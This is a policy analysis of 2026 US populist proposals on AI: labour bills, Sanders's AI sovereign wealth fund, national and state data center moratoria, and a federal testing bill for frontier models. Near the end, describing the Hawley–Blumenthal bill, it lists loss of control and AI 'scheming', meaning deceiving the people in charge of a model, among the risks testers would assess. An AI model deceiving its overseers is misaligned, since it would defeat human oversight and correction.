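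Hawley is closer to Sanders on unions than most Republicans are. His Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would stop employers from dragging out talks on a new union's first contract, passed the House in June 2026, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). Sanders's staff also wanted faster first contracts. But Hawley's bill would help workers who have already formed a union, while Sanders would rewrite labor law so that many more could form one. Sanders would also put workers' representatives on company boards.

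Steve Bannon has warned people around Trump that AI could destroy jobs, SAN reported, but the remedy he has urged on the president is mandatory testing and approval of powerful AI systems. His best-known demand on employment is to end the H-1B visa, which lets companies hire foreigners for skilled jobs. He quarreled publicly with Elon Musk over it in the winter of 2024–25. In November 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene announced a bill to phase out the program. Immigrants, the third group in right-wing populism, are mostly absent from its case against AI, but they do appear in its arguments about jobs. Shannon Everett, the founder of American Truckers United, told the Dallas Express that AI and immigration together were "an extinction-level event for American workers in the trades".

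Fewer visas might open some jobs to American programmers, but they would not help programmers whose work AI can do, and a company that cannot hire from abroad has one more reason to automate. Sanders has also attacked the H-1B program, arguing that companies use it to replace Americans with cheaper workers. He wanted to give guest workers more bargaining power by raising their pay and letting them change employers easily, so that companies would gain less from hiring them. Bannon objects to the same practice but wants the foreign workers gone.

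### What could pass

Left and right populists agree most easily on measuring job losses from AI. Sanders's staff also wanted companies to report when automation caused a layoff, and to give notice of smaller layoffs than federal law now covers.

Retraining has wide support in Congress, and many of the recent bills on AI and work would pay for it, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, would charge the AI industry for job training and a stronger safety net. His *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) won praise from the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien. Sanders's staff were less hopeful about training, writing that nobody can tell a factory worker to learn to code if AI takes the coding job too.

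Democrats have also proposed longer unemployment benefits. A bill by Ron Wyden of Oregon, with Elizabeth Warren among its sponsors, would pay them for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That threshold is more than twice the November rate.

Of these issues, taxes divide the two camps most. Sanders and Casar would tax automation but let it proceed, while Hawley would ban automation in trucking. Democrats could put a robot tax in a budget bill and pass it in the Senate with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto it. The Hawley–Warner bill would need 60 votes there, but it already has a Republican author. If senators reintroduce it in January, it will probably go to the committee that Sanders expects to chair.

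## Who should share in AI profits: Sanders's public wealth fund and the responses from the right

Bernie Sanders's tax on automation would raise money from companies that use AI. On June 1, 2026, he outlined a much larger tax on the companies that build it. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make every large AI company give half its stock to a public wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. On June 5, President Trump told reporters that a partnership between AI companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing". *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon wanted the government to force the companies to give up half their equity.

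### Half of every large AI company

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips and other AI computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. All the leading models exceed that training threshold. The test counts sales rather than profits, so a company that loses money could still owe half its stock. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that part would owe stock. Google would find this difficult, because its search engine relies on its AI models.

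Companies would have to pay in new shares, not cash. Each would issue shares to the Treasury until it held half of the total, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. An investor with ten of the original shares would see their stake fall from 10% to 5%. The company would keep all its money and equipment and should be worth about as much as before, but each share would be worth half as much.

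Part of what Sanders calls a one-time tax would recur. Whenever a company issued more shares, to raise money or pay its staff, it would have to give the fund the same number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion after the tax sells new shares for $10 billion. The company is now worth $110 billion and the fund still owns half, so the fund has gained $5 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Many AI companies depend on new investment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cited internal documents in which OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. If OpenAI sold shares to cover that loss, about $7 billion of value would pass to the fund. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

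Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would place as many directors on each company's board as their votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so cost the other shareholders money.

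The fund would hold half the votes, and the private shareholders could force a tie if they all voted together. They rarely would, so the commission would probably control most of the companies. Founders could not prevent this with shares that carry extra votes, because the fund would receive half of every class of stock.

### A thousand dollars a year

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million residents. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) incorrectly describes the annual payment as monthly. Alaska's oil fund, one of Sanders's models, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

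The payment is less certain than Sanders makes it sound. His bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but Congress would still have to approve the spending, and it could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

The source of the cash is also unclear, since the fund would own shares. For the fund to collect $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half. Companies that lose money can't do that. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares, though the commissioners could apparently choose to. If they sold 5% of the fund's shares in the first year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to 47.5%, and its share of the votes would fall too.

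Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if AI stocks fell by half, the payment would also fall by half, to about $515.

A fund worth $7 trillion implies companies worth $14 trillion. In June private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Even with Anthropic added, independent AI developers probably made up less than a third of that $14 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data center owners and the AI businesses of large technology companies.

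Sanders calls AI a "public resource" because companies trained their models on people's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. That is a good moral reason for the public to claim part of what a model developer earns, but a weaker one for taking half of a company that makes chips or warehouse robots, even if much of its business depends on those models.

### Trump, Vance and Bannon

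Trump was already more willing than most Republicans to have the government own shares. His administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to Lichtenberg. Trump also ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, though he did not mention AI as a reason. When reporters brought up Sanders's plan, Trump said that the economic views of his voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart" (Fortune, 2026).

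Trump's terms were very different from Sanders's. Axios' *Trump* (2026) described Trump's idea as a small ownership stake, and the talks with companies were about shares they would give voluntarily. Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that he had also raised the possibility of a public dividend. On November 1, Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026) still described him as considering stakes.

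Vice President J.D. Vance gave a fuller argument in a podcast interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. He said that the main consequence of the industrial revolution was that "rich people got way richer", not mass joblessness, and that this led to fascism and communism in Europe. But he opposes sharing the gains through yearly payments, which he thinks make the poor subservient to the rich. He prefers "pre-distribution", which he describes as giving ordinary people "a seat at the bargaining table".

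Sanders's plan has some of this too, because the public would own stock and have votes before there was any profit. The difference is partly in who would hold the stock and votes. Under Sanders's bill, a federal commission would bargain for everyone. Vance compared his idea to workers bargaining collectively with an employer, but he has not explained how that would work for AI companies.

Bannon made his best-known statement on the subject at a Washington conference in September. He said AI executives want to "socialize all the risk", including the cost of any bailouts, and "keep all the upside", as Shepard and Birnbaum reported. He meant that taxpayers would cover the losses if the AI boom collapsed, while a few owners would take the profits if it succeeded. His claim about the upside is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had already discussed giving the government some of its stock, although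 an owner who gives away 5% still keeps nearly all the upside.

Bannon's demand looks almost identical to Sanders's, since both would force companies to give up half their equity, though Nolan wrote that Bannon "went further." Bannon does not seem to have said who would vote the shares or receive the profits. He prefers to act by executive order, which cannot impose a tax, so he would need Congress to pass something like Sanders's bill unless the companies agreed to give up their stock.

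Josh Hawley does not appear to have taken a position on public shares or dividends.

Much of the right rejects public stakes altogether. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and warned of a Chinese-style system of social control in the United States. Kyrylenko, writing in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, objected that government stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, treated the two politicians' ideas as one. That goes too far, because a small gift of stock would leave private owners in charge.

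### What the companies have offered

OpenAI's Sam Altman began pitching government ownership to the administration in early 2025, well before Sanders announced his bill. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that could send its returns directly to citizens. By July the company was in very preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of its stock and wanted other AI companies to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). One possibility was to put shares in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

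If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per resident. If the government kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each resident would get about $6 a year. The 50% stake Sanders proposes would pay each resident about $62 a year.

Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to the technology. Yet Trump's June announcement surprised the company, and a person close to Anthropic said the company was not discussing a stake with the administration. Musk has called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" that the federal government would pay by check, which would not by itself give anyone a share of xAI.

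| Proposal | Public stake | Compulsory? | What the public would receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders | 50% | Yes | Votes, board seats, and payments or public services |
| Bannon | 50% | Yes | Not specified |
| Trump | Small | No | A "partnership", possibly with a dividend |
| OpenAI | Possibly 5% | No | Shares in personal accounts or payments from a fund |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Investment accounts and national wealth funds |
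| Musk | None | Not applicable | Government checks |

Sanders cites all three companies as evidence that the industry supports the idea of a public fund. The companies support sharing some of the money, but none has offered to give the public control, which is the part of his bill that their executives would lose the most from.

Investors in AI companies doubted OpenAI's motives. One who holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. The timing supports this reading, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

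### Could Congress take the shares?

The Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning property, among the states by population. Apportioning a tax on AI stock would be impractical because the companies and their shareholders are concentrated in a few states. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, but a founder whose shares have risen in value may not have income in the constitutional sense until the shares are sold. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Congress can tax such unrealized gains without apportionment, and four justices indicated that it cannot.

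Sanders's bill is written to avoid this problem. It imposes an "excise tax" on companies for carrying on AI business, and an excise tax need only be uniform across the country. In 1911 the Court upheld a federal tax on doing business as a corporation, but that tax was based on a company's income. Sanders's tax would take half of the company's ownership, so judges might treat it as a property tax.

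They might also see it as a seizure, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. In 2015 the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. Sanders's lawyers could answer that the raisin program was not a tax, and that taxes do not normally require compensation. Letting companies pay in cash would strengthen that answer, but the public would lose its votes in any company that chose cash.

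### Would the companies leave?

Policy analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work offshore. Sanders tried to block the simplest way to avoid the tax by moving abroad. An American AI company taken over by a foreign one would usually still count as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders kept a majority, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States.

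These rules would not stop entrepreneurs from starting their next companies abroad or investors from putting money there. The threshold would add to the incentive to go abroad, because a company would owe nothing at $199 million in AI sales but half its stock at $201 million. A small company near the threshold might turn away customers or sell itself to a foreign buyer. A lower rate that rose with company size would reduce the problem, as would exempting new investment from the matching rule.

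Sanders would accept some lost investment, because he also wants the public to be able to "slow [AI] down". But slower growth would mean smaller payments, so his bill's two aims conflict.

### An owner that is also the regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," he wrote, as quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. DeHaven also distinguishes Sanders's fund from those of Norway and Alaska, which invest revenue from resources those governments already owned or controlled.

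The conflict would also affect voters. If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI stocks by 20%, each resident's payment under Sanders's plan would fall by about $200. Residents would complain to members of Congress, some of whom might then oppose a rule they would otherwise have supported. With OpenAI's 5%, the loss would be about a dollar, which voters would barely notice. The worry there is that a company could use a gift of stock to win a favorable decision from its regulators.

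Sanders's bill would bar the commissioners from owning AI stock or taking a job with an AI company for five years after leaving, and would require them to publish their votes. It would also give the fund's directors a legal duty to consider public safety, which ordinary directors lack. These rules would make corruption less likely but would not remove Congress's interest in a large dividend.

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, has a different concern, that the fund could weaken competition among AI companies. Federal law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because the companies might stop competing. The fund would have directors at every large AI company, all with the same instructions. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when the directors share the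 same goals.

Bannon stressed the risk of bailouts, and Sanders's bill bars using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still use other money, and would have more reason to if a collapse would end a payment that every voter received. Lichtenberg called a stake in unprofitable companies "a bailout in a blazer". This would be true if the government bought the shares, but neither Sanders nor OpenAI has proposed buying them.

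### Money and control

Sanders, Bannon and Vance all object to a few people keeping most of the gains from AI. A remedy all three could support would probably have to leave out the commission. Many on the right would oppose federal directors with a duty to promote environmental sustainability, and progressives might regret creating those seats once a Republican president and Congress could fill them.

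Putting shares in personal accounts would avoid that dispute and is close to what Vance and OpenAI have described. Trump could also sign a law to do this without reversing himself. The administration would probably need a new law even for a voluntary stake, because it acquired its Intel shares under a chip manufacturing law that does not cover AI developers. But Sanders wants the public to be able to block companies' decisions, which millions of people with a few shares each could not do.

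Sanders's bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats could then revive its stock tax in a budget bill, as they could with a robot tax. But the Senate's rules for budget bills would make it harder to keep the provisions on splitting up companies and choosing their directors, since those have little to do with revenue.

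## Data centers: a national halt, protection for electricity customers and local bans

Another of Bernie Sanders's bills would halt the construction of AI data centers nationwide. Its conditions include sharing AI companies' wealth with the public. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on March 25, 2026. Six weeks earlier, Josh Hawley had introduced a narrower bill to keep data centers from raising other people's electricity costs, and in November he called for a national halt too. By then, New York and Texas had each stopped issuing some of the permits that large data centers need.

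### How a data center can raise household bills

A data center that draws 20 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity as 16,000 homes, and many new ones are far larger. Omaar, in *The Grid Act Is the Wrong Way to Protect Consumers*, describes two ways in which such demand could raise household bills. The utility may need new lines and substations, and regulators may let it spread the cost over all its customers. Extra demand can also force more expensive power plants to run, and in many regions the market pays every generator the price of the most expensive plant needed. If a data center pushes that price from $40 to $50 per megawatt-hour, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month could pay $9 more a month. According to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, pending requests to draw power from New York's grid totaled nearly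 12 gigawatts in May 2026, more than a third of the state's record peak demand.

Developers often request power for sites they never build, so the real increase in demand will be smaller than the total requested. Where the grid has spare capacity, a data center can lower other customers' bills because it helps pay for existing lines and plants. The effect on bills depends largely on how regulators divide the costs.

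### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill, would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centers, and upgrading existing ones, from the day it became law. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Because the bill defines a data center to include its equipment, a company might break the law by replacing old chips with better ones.

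The halt would last until Congress expressly ended it by passing one or more laws that met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before release, to ensure that the products were safe and did not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the companies' wealth with the public. Data centers built afterward could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

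These conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could lift the halt with an ordinary law that met none of them. The bill would matter more because it would change what happens when Congress does nothing. Companies can keep building now, but under the halt they would have to wait for a new law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Sanders could then bargain for the rest of his program from a much stronger position.

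Bernie Sanders openly wants to slow AI as well as construction. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, she gave a wider set of reasons, including government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

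Nine House Democrats joined her as sponsors. But a week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would vote on data center energy bills, not on a halt.

Support for a national halt grew after the November elections. On November 17, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine stood outside the Capitol with two newly elected Democrats and called for one (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). McGovern is the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, also supports a moratorium. Both will probably lead their committees in January, when the present bill will lapse. In Edwards's *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data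 center crackdown* (2026), Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute said a similar bill was likely but that it was "unclear how much steam it will gain". Trump, whose administration has promoted data centers, could veto it.

### Hawley's GRID Act and DeSantis's plan

Hawley wrote the US Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) with Richard Blumenthal, his partner on the GUARD Act. Companies could keep building data centers under the bill, but any new one of 20 megawatts or more would have to get all its electricity, including backup power, from sources separate from the public grid. The rule would begin 180 days after enactment and apply to every data center not yet operating. A company that broke it would pay at least $1 million a day.

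Existing data centers would have ten years to leave the grid. Until then, the energy secretary would have to certify each year that each data center had not raised other customers' rates. A company whose data center had raised them could still get the certification by paying to offset the increase.

The certificate fits the bill's purpose better than the ban. A data center that paid its full costs for ten years, or even lowered its neighbors' bills, would still have to disconnect. Omaar objects that the bill singles out data centers for punishment, and would prefer to modernize how the grid handles all large users. Leaving the grid also may not fully protect households, because a data center with its own gas plant still competes with utilities for gas and turbines. People living nearby would also have a power plant next to the data center.

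*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (Josh Hawley's office, 2026) presented the bill as a way to keep Trump's promise that Americans would not pay higher electricity bills because of data centers. Trump has also proclaimed that technology companies must pay the full cost of their energy. But the federal bill he said he would sign, Senator Jon Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act, was much weaker and would have required states only to consider standards for dividing the costs. Senate Democrats blocked it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless".

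Ron DeSantis proposed a different remedy for Florida in December 2025. Data centers could stay on the grid, but utilities would not be allowed to charge residents more to serve the data centers, and local governments could block new ones. Trump's order against state AI laws, issued the same month, made an exception for data center infrastructure, so this part of DeSantis's program was less exposed to a federal challenge than his AI "bill of rights".

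The local veto is also one of the conditions in Sanders's bill. Hawley and Sanders share more than a concern about electricity bills. Hawley's GRID Act would require agreements with unions to build the new power plants and make companies disclose their deals with utilities and governments. In September Hawley introduced a bill to end special tax breaks for data centers in low-income communities. Climate change is the main item on Sanders's list that Hawley's proposals don't address.

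*In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026) reported on November 11 that Hawley wanted a national halt. He had listed it among Republican priorities for the last six weeks of the party's majority, between defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. His spokesperson said the halt should last until Congress guaranteed "no rate increases". That guarantee is a small part of what Sanders wants. If Congress passed it, Hawley would have no stated reason to continue the halt, but Sanders would still want federal approval of AI products, protection for workers and a share of the companies' wealth.

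### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine almost became the first state with a data center moratorium. In April its legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24. She said in her office's announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, that she supported a moratorium and would have signed one that exempted a $550 million data center planned for a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base.

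Seth Berry of Our Power, a group that campaigned for the bill, called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse" (Route Fifty, *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban*, 2026). Emails later showed that the developer had asked for local letters of support to give Mills "cover" for the veto (O'Connor, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, 2026). The request makes the letters weaker evidence of local feeling, but the town had worked on the project for two years, so its support was probably real.

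The legislature failed to override the veto. Mills signed a separate law that bars data centers from the state's business tax incentives and created a council that will recommend rules by January 29, 2027 (Office of Governor Janet Mills, *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). Berry had predicted that opponents would turn to action "community by community". By September the conservative town of Dover-Foxcroft was considering a six-month ban, although nobody was likely to build a data center there (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*).

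New York's legislature then passed a one-year halt for data centers above 20 megawatts, along with new electricity and water rates for them and labor protections, according to New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, issued an executive order with a higher threshold of 50 megawatts. It pauses certain state environmental permits and exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care or education. The order is narrower than the description in Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), which reported that the state would block construction of any new large data center for up to a year.

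The order may also last longer than a year. It sets no deadline and runs until the state completes an environmental study, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause was still in effect in early December. State officials must hold a technical conference by December 31 on connecting data centers to the grid and must publish proposals by February 12, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

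In Texas, Republican governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt that lasted eight weeks. He had signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centers in 2015, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". After rural communities objected, he told the state's grid operator in August 2026 to audit every data center that wanted a connection. On September 21 he ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until the state had reviewed their effects on the grid and water supply.

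*Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that some permits went through an automated filing system despite the order, and that the agency suspended 17 construction approvals after advocacy groups found out. Hinojosa, a Democrat, had called the pause "a scam" and predicted that Abbott would lift it right after the election. Abbott lost to her on November 3, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, although the grid operator did not plan to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first approvals was for a gas plant to power a data center planned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

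Abbott's office said the grid operator had finished gathering information. But he had said the pause was needed for a review, and the pause ended before anyone had published the results, which supports Hinojosa's suspicion. She takes office on January 19 and wants a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes lasting protections. She will have Republican help on one of them, repealing the tax exemption, which 23 senators support, including the chair of the state senate's finance committee.

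| Halt | What it stops | What ends it | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers nationwide | Federal laws on AI safety, workers, shared wealth and data centers | No vote in either chamber |
| Hawley's proposal | New data centers nationwide | A federal guarantee of no rate increases | A public call for action |
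| Maine bill | Permits above 20 megawatts | November 2027 | Vetoed |
| New York order | Some state permits, 50 megawatts and up | A state environmental study | In effect |
| Texas order | State environmental permits | State reviews of power and water | Lifted in November |

Local governments have gone further than most states. In the November elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the developers in all but one, Mesa reported. These places are not typical, because residents usually organize a vote only when they are already angry. Still, developers canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to an analysis by the news site Heatmap cited in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

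A local ban may only move a data center. After one developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away. States face the same problem. Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, vetoed state rules on data centers, and one of his deputies then urged Congress to pass them (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*). It may help explain this that a national rule would not give neighboring states an advantage.

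### The case for building

Jay is an example of what a town can gain from a data center. Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developer estimated as many as 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The data center would also pay property tax on a polluted site that earlier developers had failed to revive.

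Critics reply that few of the jobs last. By Mills's figures, the data center in Jay would take about $5.5 million of investment for each permanent job. The tax revenue can be worth more to a small town than the jobs, but only if the town and the state do not give it up to attract the developer. Partly for this reason, Sanders, Hawley and many Texas legislators object to subsidies. Mills's veto and her end to tax incentives are consistent with that objection, since together they would let Jay have its data center without state business incentives.

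Many construction unions oppose a halt because their members build and wire data centers. Sanders tries to address their concern by requiring union jobs at any data center built after the moratorium, and Hinojosa wants licensed union labor on Texas projects. Neither promise helps an electrician whose current job stops during a moratorium, and Sanders's bill could stop work at every AI data center under construction in the country.

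Many Democrats would rather make companies pay than stop them from building. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, wrote the Power for the People Act to make them pay. *Van Hollen Leads New Bill to Ensure Americans Aren't Footing the Bill*, from his office, quotes Cory Booker of New Jersey as saying the act would protect consumers and keep America "at the cutting edge of innovation". Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the development pause, has also sponsored a bill on electricity costs, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Spotlight BYOG* (2026). The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey have announced stricter rules for data centers without a general halt. Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards that the investment, "done right", could pay for clean energy and a stronger grid.

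These proposals address the complaint about bills at a lower cost than a moratorium. The economist Matt Hasan, quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026), agreed with Hawley that AI companies should not pass their costs on to households, but called a national halt "a blunt and economically costly response". Supporters of a halt can reply that companies are building now, and that a rule passed in two years may come too late for people whose utility has already spent the money.

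Competition with China is a stronger argument against a national halt than against any of the state measures. A White House spokesman told Mickle in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* that American AI dominance was needed for national security and economic leadership. If New York refuses a data center, Ohio may accept it, in which case the country loses little computing power. If the whole country stopped building, companies would have to build abroad or wait. OpenAI is already planning a large data center in the United Arab Emirates.

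Sanders anticipated this, and his bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those he wants from Congress. At first, the ban would cover nearly every country, including close allies. American companies would find it much harder to move their computing overseas, but China makes some of its own chips and could keep building with those.

The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of slowing AI development, but both said they would support this if other countries slowed down too. Sanders's halt would begin whether or not other countries did. Someone who puts a high probability on disaster from advanced AI could accept the risk of China gaining ground, because a slower American industry might still be safer, but that reason doesn't apply to someone whose concern is their electricity bill.

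### Opposing the buildings or opposing AI

Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, who call themselves "hard-core Republicans", sued to stop a data center 300 yards from their home. They feared it would drain the local aquifer. They also paid for a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," Bart Snyder told Mickle, referring to people of any party.

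Such alliances are easy to form because their members only have to agree about one data center. In Howell Township, Michigan, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in September 2025, and more than a hundred spoke against a proposed data center. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The township imposed a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later withdrew. Understanding AI doubts that such opponents will stay involved in broader AI questions once they have won. It also argues that they exaggerate the water problem, because data centers use little water compared with factories or farms. That is true nationally, but a data center could still matter to a farmer who draws on the same aquifer.

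Many of the objections are environmental. Mesa reported that critics around the country complain about water use and pollution from new gas generators, as well as noise and power bills. Democrats generally worry more about the environment than Republicans, and only Sanders's bill makes climate change a condition for building. But some Republicans share the local worries, and the Snyders' fear for their water is an environmental concern even if they would not call it one.

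Gallup found in March that 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. A majority that large must include many Republicans. But the figure does not show why people object, and someone who dislikes the noise or the loss of farmland may not object to AI itself.

Sanders wants a national halt on data centers mostly as a way to slow AI. Computing power is easier to restrict than software because a data center needs land, permits and a lot of electricity. The Snyders might have little objection to a data center that was silent, used no water and lowered its neighbors' bills. Sanders would still want the halt, since the models inside could take just as many jobs. Hinojosa's position is closer to the Snyders'. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN after her victory.

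Hawley's position is less clear. He fears that AI will destroy jobs and harm children, but his only condition for lifting the halt concerns electricity rates. When reporters asked him about Sanders's bill in the spring, he said only that it got at "the real concern people have". A deal on rates would meet his stated demand and satisfy many local opponents, but it would leave Sanders with fewer allies for his other conditions. Slowing AI itself would require a law that applies to the laboratories.

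## Controls on the most capable AI systems: the Hawley–Blumenthal and Sanders–Casar bills

Josh Hawley has proposed a law that would make AI companies submit their most powerful models to government testing. Bernie Sanders has proposed one that would stop the companies from building more powerful models until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Other proposals would let the government shut down a model in an emergency, or make companies pay for the harm their models do.

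### Compulsory testing

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a month before the GUARD Act, covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the threshold in Sanders's wealth fund bill. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The threshold could therefore stay the same for years while companies learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

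The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Every company that builds, owns or substantially modifies a covered model would have to take part, starting when it took steps toward a training run. On request, the company would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company that refused could not release the model outside the company, either as a product or as a free download. The penalty for refusing, or for releasing the model anyway, would be at least $1 million a day. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the minimum alone might not deter it.

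The department's testers would attack a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers are likely to. They would estimate how likely the model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, danger to critical infrastructure and "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge of the model. It also covers "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. Testers can find out whether a model lies, but testing for damage to the labor market seems much harder because that damage depends on what employers do with the model.

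After testing a model, the department would send the company a report on the risks it had found and recommend ways to contain them. A company that had cooperated could legally release the model whatever the results. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not require the company to wait for the report before release.

The program is meant to inform Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements, and then update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

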